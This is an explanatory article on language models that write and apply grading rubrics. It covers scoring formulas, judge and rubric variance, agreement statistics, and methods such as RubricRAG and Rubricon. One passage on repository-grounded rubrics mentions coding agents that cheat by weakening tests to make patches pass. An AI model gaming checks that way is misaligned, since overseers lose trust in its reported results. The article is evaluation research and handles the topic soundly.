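# Agent-written grading rubrics and the variance they add to AI evaluation

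## What is a grading rubric, and where can chance enter when models write and apply it?

A grading rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, used to score an answer to a task. Rubrics come from educational measurement, where they turn a teacher's unspoken sense of good work into standards that another teacher can apply. AI developers now use them to evaluate large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding assistants. Rubrics are useful for tasks such as writing a legal memo or summarizing a medical consultation, where many different texts would serve equally well and a program can't check the answer against a key, as it can for arithmetic.

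Language models now often write the rubric as well as apply it. Either step can produce a different result when rerun, so an answer's score depends partly on chance.

### A rubric for one email

Suppose a user asks a model to write an email asking their landlord to repair the heating, which broke on Monday. The user has already phoned the landlord once, without result. The model writes a polite 120-word email that describes the fault, says it began on Monday, mentions the phone call and asks for a repair "before the weekend". Below is an invented rubric for this task, with the email's results. A weight of 3 marks a must-have, and a weight of 1 marks a nice-to-have.

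| Criterion | Weight | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Describes the fault and when it began | 3 | met |
| Asks for the repair by a definite date | 3 | not met |
| Mentions the earlier phone call | 2 | met |
| Keeps a courteous tone | 1 | met |
| Runs to fewer than 200 words | 1 | met |

The model that applies the rubric is the judge, and each entry in the last column is a verdict: the judge's decision on one criterion for one answer. The met criteria carry 7 of the 10 points of weight, so the email scores 0.7. In general, if criterion i has weight wᵢ, and its verdict sᵢ is 1 when met and 0 when not, the score is

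S = Σ wᵢsᵢ / Σ wᵢ

Gerek, Zahorulko and colleagues (2026), in *Repository-Grounded Rubrics for Execution-Free Evaluation of Coding Agents*, use this formula to score changes to software. They hide the weights from the judge to keep them from influencing its verdicts. They interpret a score of 0.8 as an estimate that the answer satisfies 80% of the weighted requirements in the rubric, not as the probability that the software works.

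Other evaluators vary the formula. *Autorubric*, an open-source grading tool (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), also accepts negative weights, which subtract points when an answer contains a listed fault. All-or-nothing grading replaces the fraction with a pass or fail. An answer passes only if it meets every criterion, so the email above would fail.

The score of 0.7 could change if the judge graded the email again or a model wrote a new rubric. It is unclear whether "before the weekend" counts as a definite date, so a judge that rejects the phrase on one run may accept it on the next, raising the score to 1.0. A model writing a new rubric might replace the phone-call criterion with one of equal weight about the landlord's legal duty to make repairs. The email doesn't mention that duty, so its score would fall to 0.5. The spread in an answer's score is called judge variance when it comes from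 the same judge applying the same rubric again, and rubric variance when it comes from a model writing a new rubric for the same task.

### How models came to do both jobs

Models were used to judge answers before they were used to write rubrics. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues tested whether strong models could replace people in grading chatbots' replies to open-ended questions (*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, June 2023). GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, agreed with human preferences more than 80% of the time, about as often as people agreed with one another. They also found that some judges favoured whichever answer came first, or the longer one.

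Those judges compared two whole answers or gave one overall grade. The survey *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls such grading holistic. Analytic rubrics score several dimensions of quality separately, and atomic rubrics, like the one for the email, reduce every criterion to a yes-or-no question.

Experts wrote some of the most detailed atomic rubrics in 2025. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), which OpenAI released in April, asks AI agents to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. An author of each paper helped write its rubric, and the 20 rubrics together contain 8,316 pass/fail criteria. The criteria in each rubric form a tree, in which each branch's score is the weighted average of the scores below it. A human expert needed tens of hours to grade one attempt. A model judge did it for about $66 and matched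 the experts' verdicts about 83% of the time. HealthBench, another OpenAI benchmark from 2025, applied expert-written criteria to a broad range of clinical scenarios.

A model could thus take over the grading, but writing the rubrics still took several weeks per paper, and Starace and colleagues suggested that later projects try using models to help. By January 2026, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, had published model-written rubrics for about 110,000 questions. Three months later, *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) reported that a clinician spent about 18 minutes on each usable rubric for a medical note, at a cost of roughly $29.50, while a model wrote one for about two cents. In November 2026, Gerek and colleagues used an agent that explores the software before it writes the rubrics, at a median cost of 25 cents each.

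Because models can write rubrics quickly and at low cost, they now write them in bulk, and no expert reads most of them. An evaluator can also have a model write the same rubric five times and check whether the score stays the same, which nobody would do with a rubric that takes weeks to write.

### Where a score can change

Between a task and its score lie several steps, and most of them can come out differently on a second attempt.

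The evaluator first picks the tasks. A benchmark contains a finite set of them, and another equally good set would give a somewhat different average score because some tasks are harder than others.

Next, the rubric generator (the model or agent that writes the rubric) turns each task into criteria. On a second run it may pick other requirements, word the same requirement more strictly, shift the weights or write a longer list. Gerek and colleagues describe this as sampling. A task entails a large population of requirements that nobody lists in full, and each rubric draws some of them. The resulting error includes requirements that the generator leaves out and criteria that do not belong, such as one that only a particular solution could meet. Li and colleagues warn that a generator given only the question tends to produce generic or invented criteria, so they also give theirs a sample answer.

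The system under test then writes its answer. Language models usually pick each word partly at random, so the same request made again would produce a different email, perhaps one with a proper date.

In the simplest setup, the judge reads the task, the answer and the criteria, then gives all its verdicts in a single call. A grading agent can also open files or run code before it decides. Randomness in the judge can flip a borderline verdict, and so can the evaluator's choices, such as which model judges and how the instructions are worded. Rao and Callison-Burch make a separate call for each criterion, because when a judge considers several at once, its verdict on one may influence its verdict on another. Gerek and colleagues send all the criteria in one call, which is cheaper.

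The last step, aggregation, adds no randomness because it is arithmetic. The same verdicts and weights always yield the same score under a given set of rules, but the evaluator has to choose those rules. *Autorubric*, for example, lets a judge decline to give a verdict when the answer contains too little information. The evaluator must then decide whether to skip that criterion, count it as zero or give partial credit.

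Gerek and colleagues treat raw scores as comparable only among answers graded with the same rubric. An email that scores 0.7 under one rubric is not necessarily better than one that scores 0.5 under another, because the second rubric may be more demanding.

### The system's variation and the measurement's

Some of this spread is real inconsistency in the system being evaluated, as when a coding agent solves a problem on one attempt and fails on the next. Anyone who plans to rely on the agent should know about it. El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue in *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* for treating that kind of variability as a signal. The email whose score moved from 0.7 to 1.0, by contrast, had not changed, so that spread comes from the measurement.

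Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, gives the standard way to split the variance of scores when the scoring itself is fixed:

total variance = data variance + prediction variance

Data variance reflects how much a model's expected score differs from question to question. Prediction variance reflects how much its score differs between repeated answers to the same question, averaged over the questions. Averaging many answers per question reduces prediction variance but does not change data variance.

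A model judge adds further sources of variance. *CyclicJudge* (2026) separates the variance due to the scenario, the tested system's generation and the judge. A single grading cannot separate them. *RAR^2* (2026) points out that when a judge grades each answer only once, real differences between answers are mixed with the judge's inconsistency. Grading the same answer repeatedly reveals that inconsistency. Rubric variance can be measured in a similar way, by keeping the answer fixed, having the generator write the rubric again, and grading with each version enough times to distinguish rubric variance from judge variance.

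The distinction also affects which errors a larger benchmark can reduce. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) shows by simulation that adding questions does not shrink the error that comes from choosing one judge or one wording of its instructions. An evaluator who accounts only for the number of questions will report a narrower margin of error as the benchmark grows, even though another judge would have produced a different figure. In the simulations, these margins contained the true value less and less often as questions were added.

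### Measuring spread and agreement

The standard deviation measures how far scores typically fall from their mean. It is the square root of the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. If three gradings of the email give 0.7, 0.7 and 1.0, the mean is 0.8 and the standard deviation is about 0.14.

Pearson's correlation, the usual kind, measures how closely two sets of scores follow a straight line, on a scale from −1 to 1. Adding a constant to every score doesn't change it, so a judge that marks every answer 20 points too high can still correlate perfectly with a human. Rank correlation compares only the order. Spearman's version is Pearson's correlation computed on ranks instead of scores. Kendall's tau is the share of answer pairs that the two rankings order the same way, minus the share they order differently. Without ties, a tau of 0.5 means the rankings agree on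 three pairs in four.

For yes-or-no verdicts the obvious measure is the percentage of matches, but two judges who both mark most criteria as met will match often by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each judge uses each verdict. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. When Rao and Callison-Burch had Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash apply the same expert rubrics to the same research reports, the two models agreed on 78.5% of verdicts, but kappa was only 0.53, which implies chance agreement of about 54%. Krippendorff's alpha makes the same kind of correction but also handles more than two raters and graded scales, which makes it convenient for many reruns of one judge.

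AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed once an outside test has sorted answers into good and bad. It is the probability that a randomly chosen good answer scores higher than a randomly chosen bad one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 means every good answer scores higher than every bad one. Gerek and colleagues report an average AUROC of 0.826 within tasks, where a good answer is a software change that passes the task's tests.

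### Reliability, validity and bias

Reliability is how closely repeated measurements agree, and validity is how well they capture what they are meant to measure. A judge can be highly reliable without being very valid. Tiwari (2026) gives an example in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*. LLaMA-3-8B, a small model from 2024, scored 300 answers from 0 to 100, three times each, using one fixed rubric. It gave 97.3% of the answers the same score all three times, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.275 with the average ratings of nine people, who agreed closely with one another. Its scores were also 23 points higher than theirs on average, which is a bias, or an error in a consistent direction.

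Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, found a milder form of the problem in Gemini 2.5 Flash, a widely used commercial model. The model repeated its verdicts almost perfectly when it compared the same pairs of answers again, but it chose one position in the pair about 62% of the time. Every pair appeared in both orders, so an unbiased judge would have chosen each position equally often.

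Rubric generators can fail in the same way. If a generator left the repair date out of every rubric for the landlord email, it would look stable, but the email would score well each time for the wrong reason. Repetition doesn't help either. Tiwari's judge scores still showed the 23 points even though they were averages over three runs.

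## How does an agent write a rubric?

A generator may leave the repair date out of its rubric always, sometimes or never, depending on what information it receives and whether anything tests its draft. In the simplest method, a model sees only the task and lists criteria. Other methods also give the model example answers, expert rubrics or a code repository, and some test each criterion on real answers before keeping it.

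### A single prompt

A prompt for rubric writing is mostly a style guide. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (Shen, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) includes a prompt that asks for yes-or-no criteria that each cover one point and contain every fact the judge needs. For example, "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa" is a better criterion than "mentions the capital of Canada", which requires the judge to know the answer. The prompt also suggests that a model should fail about half the criteria. The prompt in *DRACO* (2026), a method for training agents on long tasks, similarly tells the generator to skip requirements that nearly every competent run satisfies, such as giving the answer in the requested format.

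Writing a rubric in good style doesn't make up for knowledge the agent lacks. Shen and colleagues tested their rubrics on 350 pairs of answers from JudgeBench, a set of hard questions on which the judge must pick the better of two answers. GPT-4o picked correctly 55.6% of the time with no rubric, but only 42.9% of the time with rubrics it had written from the question alone. That is below chance, perhaps because both answers often met the same generic criteria and tied. When GPT-4o also saw eight sample answers while writing the rubrics, its accuracy rose to 66.8%. The benefit depends on the model. Llama 3.1 405B, judging with rubrics it had written from sample answers, was right 56.0% of the time, slightly below the 57.4% it reached without a rubric.

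When an agent writes a rubric from a single prompt, almost everything in it can change on a rerun, from the choice of requirements to their weights. An evaluator can remove most of this variation with greedy decoding, which makes the model choose the most probable next word every time. This selects one of the many rubrics the model could have written, but doesn't make that rubric better than the others.

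### Borrowing from expert rubrics

*RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) studied the rubrics that a small model, Qwen3-14B, writes with and without examples. It used HealthBench, whose physician-written rubrics give positive points for good behaviour and negative points for failures.

One HealthBench user is in labour at a rural health post with no surgery unit and asks what to do if complications arise. The physicians' rubric rewards concrete advice, such as raising the hips if the umbilical cord comes out first. Without examples, the model wrote ten criteria, most of them general points about urgency and transfer to a hospital. Its five criteria with negative points all describe good behaviour, such as not downplaying the urgency, so a judge that reads them literally would deduct points from a careful answer. The positive and negative points each total 17, so an answer meeting all ten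 criteria would score zero. If this sign error was common, it would help explain why physician-written answers averaged −0.035 under the model's rubrics and 0.366 under the physicians' own.

RubricRAG searches a library of earlier questions for the 20 most similar to the new one and puts them, with their expert rubrics, into the prompt of the model that writes the new rubric. Dhole and Agichtein scored one answer to each of 300 questions under both the generated rubrics and the physicians' rubrics. With the model's step-by-step reasoning on, the Spearman correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 with no examples, 0.466 with random examples and 0.495 with retrieved ones. Switching reasoning off raised the correlation with retrieved examples to 0.545.

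Retrieval also reduced the share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the generated rubric from 56% to 41%. But it made the rubrics more repetitive. A typical one rewards advice to transfer the patient and separately penalizes an answer that omits it, so the same advice counts twice.

*ClawTrack* (2026), a benchmark for autonomous agents, has 12,541 grading criteria, which would have been impractical to write entirely by hand. Experts wrote rubrics for 40 tasks, and Claude Opus 4.8 distilled them into a general guide for writing more. A model followed the guide to write rubrics for new tasks. After automatic checks, people revised or rejected weak criteria.

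RubricRAG used greedy decoding, and its search returns the same neighbours each time, so a rerun should give nearly the same rubric until someone changes the library. With ordinary sampling, the choice and wording of criteria would vary between runs. Chance is harder to see in *ClawTrack* because the model writes the guide once, and what that version happens to stress or omit affects every later rubric. Rewriting the rubrics from the same guide would not reveal this variation.

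### An agent that searches the repository

For some tasks, the generator can look up information it lacks. *Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) introduced this approach in January for software repairs. A later agent by Gerek and colleagues follows the same basic plan.

The agent, which runs on Claude Sonnet 4.5, receives a bug report and a copy of the project's repository from before the bug was fixed. It has 30 turns and can use one tool in each. It searches for the relevant code, opens the files and considers what a solution would need to do, but it is instructed not to fix the bug. It can read the existing tests, but not the developers' fix or the hidden tests used to check whether a fix works. It then writes a file called `rubrics.yaml`, checks that a program can read it, and submits it.

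The agent is instructed to write 13 to 26 criteria under four headings, each criterion with a weight from 1 to 3. The headings cover whether the patch (the proposed code change) makes only necessary edits, whether it does what was requested in the report, whether it avoids cheating such as weakening tests, and whether the new code can be expected to behave properly when it runs. GPT-5 then judges each patch against the rubric without running any code.

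Each criterion must name exact files or pieces of code. Raghavendra and colleagues compare the results with criteria that the same model wrote from the bug report alone:

| From the bug report alone | After searching the repository | What the agent looked up |
|---|---|---|
| Changes the parser's handling of relational operators and leaves other operators alone | Adds a `visit_Compare` method to the `EvaluateFalseTransformer` class | Found the parsing folder, opened a file and read lines 1090 to 1194 |
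| Changes the file that generates HTML for the `kbd` role | Changes the `KeyboardTransform` class in `transforms.py` | Searched the code for `kbd`, then opened `transforms.py` |

Relational operators are symbols such as < and >. A judge using the vague criterion in the first row could accept almost any plausible edit to the parser, while the grounded criterion lets the judge check whether the patch contains the named method.

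Raghavendra and colleagues tested whether this precision helps by having two open-weight models each write 16 patches for every problem in SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real bugs in Python projects. For each model and problem, they ran the hidden tests on the patch with the highest rubric score. This best-of-16 selection solved 40.6% of the problems for Qwen3-32B and 54.2% for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B. Random picks would have solved 22.6% and 39.6%, and a perfect selector 51.4% and 65.6%.

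Without repository access, the rubrics lost 4.0 percentage points for Qwen3-32B and 1.4 for Qwen3-Coder. The first loss eliminated the method's lead over asking GPT-5 how likely each patch was to be correct, which solved 37.1%. The second could be due to chance, since it is smaller than the standard error of the 54.2% figure, about 2.2 points. The evidence for searching the repository therefore comes mainly from Qwen3-32B.

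Grounded criteria can catch faults that the tests miss. In one problem, the plotting library Matplotlib crashed when saving a figure that contained a small inset chart. A patch stopped the crash by treating the inset as a box of zero size. The patch passed the hidden tests, but it failed criteria that required preserving the inset's position and size, because the layout now ignored the inset.

Agent-written rubrics can also require one particular solution. A rubric for a bug in the web framework Django required the patch to stay between lines 1218 and 1230 of one file, although a correct fix might go elsewhere. GPT-5 audited rubrics for 100 problems, including cases in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. It classified 54% of the rubric failures in those cases as useful and 46% as low-value, for instance because the criterion was too specific or repeated another.

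Randomness affects a rubric written by an agent earlier than one written from a single prompt. The agent ran at a temperature of 1.0, a setting that keeps the model's word choices random, and small differences can grow over 30 turns. A different search term can lead the agent to a different file, and the agent then names whatever it found in the criteria. The fix it considers most likely, the number of criteria and their weights can also change.

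An agent sometimes fails to write a usable rubric. Claude Sonnet 4.5 produced a valid file for 97.8% of problems and Qwen3-32B for 74.6%, and an invalid file gave every patch a score of zero. The model that writes the rubric also affects how consistently the judge grades. When GPT-5 graded 100 criteria from each model five times, its verdict changed at least once on 2% of Sonnet's criteria and 9% of Qwen's. Raghavendra and colleagues generated only one rubric per problem, at about 25 cents each, so their results don't show how often a second rubric would have selected a different patch.

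### Splitting criteria that too many answers meet

A letter to a landlord has no repository to search. For such tasks, a generator can learn from the answers themselves, because a criterion that every answer meets can't rank them. Recursive rubric decomposition, the method that Shen and colleagues propose, works in a loop:

1. A model writes a first rubric after seeing the task and eight sample answers, four each from GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.
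2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model proposes two narrower criteria.
3. One filter rejects proposals that favour the answers of a weak model, Llama 3 8B, over those of GPT-4o. Another rejects proposals that mostly repeat existing criteria.
4. The loop stops after 15 rejections.

On JudgeBench the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20. More criteria bring more overlap, so the method then gives less weight to criteria whose verdicts tend to rise and fall together. The weights are

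w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) **1**

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the criteria's scores and **1** is a column of ones. Suppose three criteria have equal variance, the first two correlate at 0.9 and the third is independent of both. The first two then get a weight of about 0.73 each, against 1 for the third, so together they count for about 1.5 criteria instead of 2. No one has to label good and bad answers to calculate this.

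With these weights, GPT-4o's accuracy on JudgeBench was 73.3%, compared with 70.0% when all criteria counted equally. The choice of sample answers mattered more. Accuracy with the same weighting fell to 62.3% when all the samples came from GPT-4o.

Splitting can also go too far. In one case, a user wanted the shortest possible sales email for a website-speed service. The first rubric had seven criteria, including a limit of 100 words. The final one had 30, including criteria for an analogy, a case study, industry statistics and an outline of the process. No short email could meet them all. The word limit was gone, leaving only a loosely worded criterion about concise language. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that their loop can pick up incidental features of the sample answers, and rely on the redundancy filter and the stopping rule to limit this.

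Chance affects every pass through the loop. New sample answers would change which criteria look too easy, and a borderline verdict can decide whether the model splits a criterion. Each split then influences the next, because the model must avoid overlap with the criteria already on the list. In RubricHub, Li and colleagues instead collect drafts from several models and have a model merge them, then add harder criteria based on two of the best answers. No single draft decides the result, but the merge is another model call that could keep different criteria if it were run again.

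### Rubricon: five drafts, tested and revised

*Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), published in October, describes a more elaborate pipeline. It starts with eight example answers to the task, five from a strong model (GPT-5.1) and three from a weak one (Llama 3.1 8B). GPT-5.1 then writes five rubrics in separate calls, each given the task, the strong answers and any expert reference material. It labels every criterion critical, major or minor, with weights of 5, 3 and 1 respectively.

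To choose among the drafts, a cheaper judge, GPT-5 mini, grades every example answer three times on every criterion. The strong-weak edge of a criterion c is the difference between the two groups' pass rates:

e(c) = (1/|Yₛ|) Σ v̄(c, y) − (1/|Y_w|) Σ v̄(c, y)

The first sum runs over the strong answers Yₛ and the second over the weak answers Y_w. The term v̄(c, y) is the share of the three verdicts in which answer y met the criterion. With five strong and three weak answers, each criterion gets 15 verdicts on strong answers and 9 on weak ones. Here are invented results for three possible criteria for the landlord email:

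| Criterion | Strong answers | Weak answers | Edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the repair by a definite date | 12 of 15 met (0.80) | 3 of 9 met (0.33) | 0.47 |
| Keeps a courteous tone | 15 of 15 met (1.00) | 9 of 9 met (1.00) | 0.00 |
| Has no more than three sentences | 7 of 15 met (0.47) | 6 of 9 met (0.67) | −0.20 |

The average edge of this small rubric is 0.09. Rubricon keeps the draft with the highest average and stores the criteria of the other four for later.

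Four steps then add criteria:

- **Gap fill** takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts if the chosen one doesn't cover them. It ignores any that every example answer passed.
- **Prompt coverage** breaks the user's request into separate requirements and writes criteria for those the rubric misses.
- **Negative probing** has the model write the worst plausible answer that still meets the whole rubric. A reviewer call, which sees the task and this answer but not the rubric, lists the defects, and another call turns them into criteria. For the landlord email, the bad answer might omit the flat's address.
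- **Completeness probing** has the model write an answer that tries to meet every criterion well. A reviewer call lists what a good answer would still need, and these omissions become criteria too.

Pruning then deletes every criterion with an edge below −0.10, such as the three-sentence limit in the table. It also deletes criteria that a model flags as easy for an evasive answer to pass, such as "does not invent personal details". The adding and pruning steps then run once more.

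The edge relies on the assumption that the strong model writes better answers on what the criterion measures. Shen and colleagues, whose filter inspired the edge, warn that this assumption can fail when people prefer brevity, caution or an admission of uncertainty. For example, if the landlord had asked for very short emails, it would be a mistake to prune the three-sentence limit.

Pruning can change a ranking considerably. In one HealthBench task, a friend has eaten peanuts and can't breathe properly. An added criterion penalized answers that said this was definitely anaphylaxis, a severe allergic reaction. This put a cautious answer above a more useful one that had scored higher on physicians' criteria. The correlation between the rubric's ranking of eight answers and the physicians' ranking fell from 0.613 to 0.420 after criteria were added, then rose to 0.925 after pruning removed this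 criterion and six others.

The example answers, the five drafts, the probing answers, the reviewers' lists and the judge's verdicts can all vary between runs of Rubricon. A single verdict can decide whether a criterion is kept. If strong and weak answers both pass a criterion two-thirds of the time, its edge is zero. One more "met" among the nine verdicts on weak answers lowers the edge to −0.11, and pruning deletes the criterion. GPT-5 mini's verdicts are fairly consistent, but scoring five drafts takes roughly 2,500 of them, so a rerun has many chances to differ.

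### Why the free agent did worse

Tkachenko and colleagues also let GPT-5.1 write rubrics however it liked. They ran it in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and gave it a folder containing the task, the example answers and any expert material. It could run commands and Python code, but these had no network access.

They compared the methods on four benchmarks with expert-written rubrics. Eight other models, some newer than GPT-5.1, answered each task, and the judge scored the answers under the generated rubric and the expert one. The table gives the average Spearman correlation between the two rankings.

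| Rubric source | ProfBench | ACE | PRBench | HealthBench | Average | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubricon, two rounds | 0.424 | 0.385 | 0.516 | 0.388 | 0.428 | 32 |
| All five drafts pooled | 0.391 | 0.387 | 0.462 | 0.367 | 0.402 | 103 |
| Recursive decomposition | 0.394 | 0.316 | 0.497 | 0.365 | 0.393 | 25 |
| Best of five drafts by edge | 0.345 | 0.352 | 0.421 | 0.339 | 0.364 | 21 |
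| Free Codex agent | 0.283 | 0.333 | 0.363 | 0.294 | 0.318 | 28 |

The agent did worse than a single call to the same model, whose drafts averaged 0.359, even though the agent used more computing time. Choosing the draft with the best edge added almost nothing, and most of Rubricon's improvement came from later steps. In the first round, negative probing raised the average from 0.362 to 0.388, and pruning raised it from 0.395 to 0.408. The second round raised it to 0.428.

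These numbers can't be compared with the 0.545 for RubricRAG, which came from ranking answers to different questions. They are also modest, but without a figure for how closely two experts' rubrics would agree, it is unclear how much higher any method could score.

The Codex agent most likely did poorly because its tools gave it little new information. Its folder held the same kinds of material that the single call received directly in its prompt, and the agent had to open the files to use them. The agent that searches a repository, by contrast, learns facts that the bug report doesn't contain.

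Feedback may also matter. Rubricon measures how a separate judge applies each criterion to strong and weak answers, and its reviewers look for faults without seeing the rubric. The free agent had to judge its own criteria. Tkachenko and colleagues argue that current models are poor judges of their own rubrics, so they built the pipeline around outside signals. Length doesn't explain the gap, since the agent's rubrics were longer than the single drafts.

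The comparison is limited because it tested only one agent, with little guidance, on questions that need a single written reply, against a pipeline that the same researchers had designed. On RubricBench, which uses human preferences between pairs of answers, the agent came within half a percentage point of Rubricon. Tkachenko and colleagues expect that agents may one day write better rubrics. The study did not include a fairer test in which the agent could call the judge and see the pass rates.

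The free agent also leaves more to chance than the other methods, because it chooses its own procedure. It might test criteria against the example answers on one run and write the rubric straight away on another. The published margins of error do not measure how much the averages would change if each method wrote its rubrics again. Tkachenko and colleagues calculated them by resampling the tasks, with one finished rubric per task from each method, so they measure only how much the averages depend on the choice of tasks.

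## Do model-written rubrics ask for what experts would ask for?

Rubricon's rankings agreed only modestly with those from expert rubrics, but a correlation doesn't show which requirements a generator missed or how much they matter. A more direct test keeps the judge fixed, replaces the model's rubric with a person's, and counts how many more answers the judge gets right. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran this test in March and found that judges got far more answers right with human rubrics. In September, however, financial analysts who compared rubrics without knowing who had written them usually chose the model's over the expert's.

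### One judge, three conditions

RubricBench contains 1,147 pairs of answers from existing human preference datasets. Both answers in a pair respond to the same request, and people have labelled one as better. Chat and coding make up about 60% of the requests, and the rest cover science and mathematics, instruction following and safety.

Annotators with experience in these fields wrote a rubric for each request without seeing either answer, so they could not tailor the criteria to the winner. Two people drafted each rubric independently, and a senior reviewer merged the drafts, keeping only criteria that had consensus. Most rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria. Some criteria cover needs the user never states, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

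Each judge then picked the better answer under three conditions: with no rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the human rubric. The table gives the percentage of correct picks.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 |
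| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 |

The strongest rubric-writing methods in the main comparison reached about 58%, compared with 50% for guessing. Switching to human rubrics typically added about 27 points. Writing its own rubric helped DeepSeek a lot, but GPT-5.1, Qwen3.5-Plus and the two Gemini models gained at most about 3 points from writing theirs.

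Poor judging can't explain most of the gap, because people also did badly with the generated rubrics. On a random sample of 100 pairs, human evaluators were right 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini. Gemini was right 83% and 54% of the time, respectively. Judges do make some errors. One chose an answer for its better explanation of the problem, even after noting that it lacked the complete replacement code the human rubric required.

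Besides being written by people, the human rubrics had the advantage that Zhang and colleagues spot-checked them against other answers to make sure they separated good from bad. The generated rubrics got no such check. But testing criteria on sample answers doesn't seem to close the gap. Rubricon, which does this, reached 59.8% when Tkachenko and colleagues ran it on RubricBench in October, even though they counted only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.10. They used GPT-5.1 to generate the rubrics, so the result doesn't show how the strongest models of late 2026 would do.

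### What the generated rubrics miss

Zhang and colleagues also compared the rubrics criterion by criterion. They counted a generated criterion as matching a human one only if essentially the same answers would satisfy both. The five generation methods matched between 26.3% and 53.8% of the human criteria. CheckEval matched the most, probably because it starts from broad criteria that people have chosen. Dhole and Agichtein likewise found that, on HealthBench, models writing rubrics without examples failed to reproduce the fine-grained clinical criteria in physicians' rubrics.

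Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call this the hallucination rate, but the name is too harsh because the human rubrics list only essentials, so a sensible extra criterion also counts as a hallucination. Generated criteria still did worse when Claude Haiku 4.5 rated how necessary each criterion was, but by much less than the hallucination rate suggests. It gave the lowest of five grades to 17.9% of the generated criteria and 10.1% of the human ones.

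Using more compute to write the rubrics didn't help. Raising the number of sampled rubrics from 4 to 32 moved GPT-4o-mini from 48.0% to 46.8%, and Gemini 3 Flash stayed near 57%. Asking the models to refine their rubrics made almost no difference. By contrast, Gemini 3 Flash reached 75.4% with two randomly chosen human criteria per request, and 85.3% with up to eight.

The flat results suggest that the generated rubrics keep missing the same requirements, or that needless criteria outweigh the useful additions. If each rubric missed a different half of the requirements, 32 of them would together cover nearly everything. Averaging over many generated rubrics will therefore give an evaluator a steadier score, but that score may be consistently wrong.

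A request in RubricBench shows what model-written rubrics can miss. A user wants Java code that converts database queries from SQL to the format used by MongoDB, a different kind of database, and asks for it "to handle all the cases". One answer offers a partial converter but claims that it handles everything. The other correctly explains that complete conversion isn't realistic and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries.

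| Rubric | Main requirements | Claims full coverage | Admits the limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Acknowledge that "all cases" is unrealistic, state what the code supports and excludes, and implement that part | Rejected | Accepted |
| Generated | Use particular tools, such as the JSqlParser library, follow a particular design pattern, and cover all cases | Accepted | Rejected |

Individually, the generated criteria resemble ordinary code review points, but the generator accepted the user's premise without checking it and made "all the cases" a requirement. The rubric covers only the form of the code, not whether the task is possible, so it passes an answer with a false claim and fails an honest one.

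The generator made a similar error when a user asked what savings of 120,000 would be worth after 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated rubric checked the arithmetic and so favoured an answer that assumed 3%.

The problem is most serious for safety requests. A generator can turn a request that a model ought to refuse into a checklist of the requested content, so a refusal fails every item. With generated rubrics, judges picked the right answer on only 25% to 39% of the safety pairs, well below chance. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 25.3% with generated rubrics to 91.3% with human rubrics in the same format.

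### Why 58% is not an everyday accuracy

It would be a mistake to conclude that generated rubrics mislead judges in about four comparisons out of ten. Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs to be difficult, keeping only those that met at least one of three conditions:

- The request combines several requirements, some of them possibly unstated.
- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, better formatted or more confident in tone.
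- Judge models make at least two distinct reasoning errors when they evaluate the pair.

Of the last two filters, one selects answers that appeal to automated judges' known biases, and the other selects pairs on which such models have already reasoned badly. These filters are probably why DeepSeek and GPT-4o-mini did worse than chance without a rubric.

Ordinary use contains many easier comparisons. Suppose that one pair in ten is as hard as those in RubricBench, and that a judge with its own rubrics gets 58% of the hard pairs and 95% of the others right. Its overall accuracy would be

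0.1 × 58% + 0.9 × 95% = 91.3%

The 10% and 95% are invented, and RubricBench measures neither. The advantage of human rubrics would also shrink in ordinary use, since a judge that is right 95% of the time has little room to improve. The benchmark is better evidence of which requirements rubric generators overlook than of how often those omissions change a result. Its figures are more relevant to evaluating refusals, impossible requests or underspecified questions than to grading routine summaries.

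### Do other models read the criteria the same way?

Even a criterion that an expert would endorse is of limited use if each judge interprets it differently. *Learning to Judge* (Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi, 2026) studied this with a framework called GER-Eval. Five models wrote criteria for dialogue, replies to instructions, news summaries and biomedical summaries. These rubrics were broader than those in RubricBench. Each covered a whole dataset and listed about five to eight qualities, such as coherence or relevance, with a definition and scale for each.

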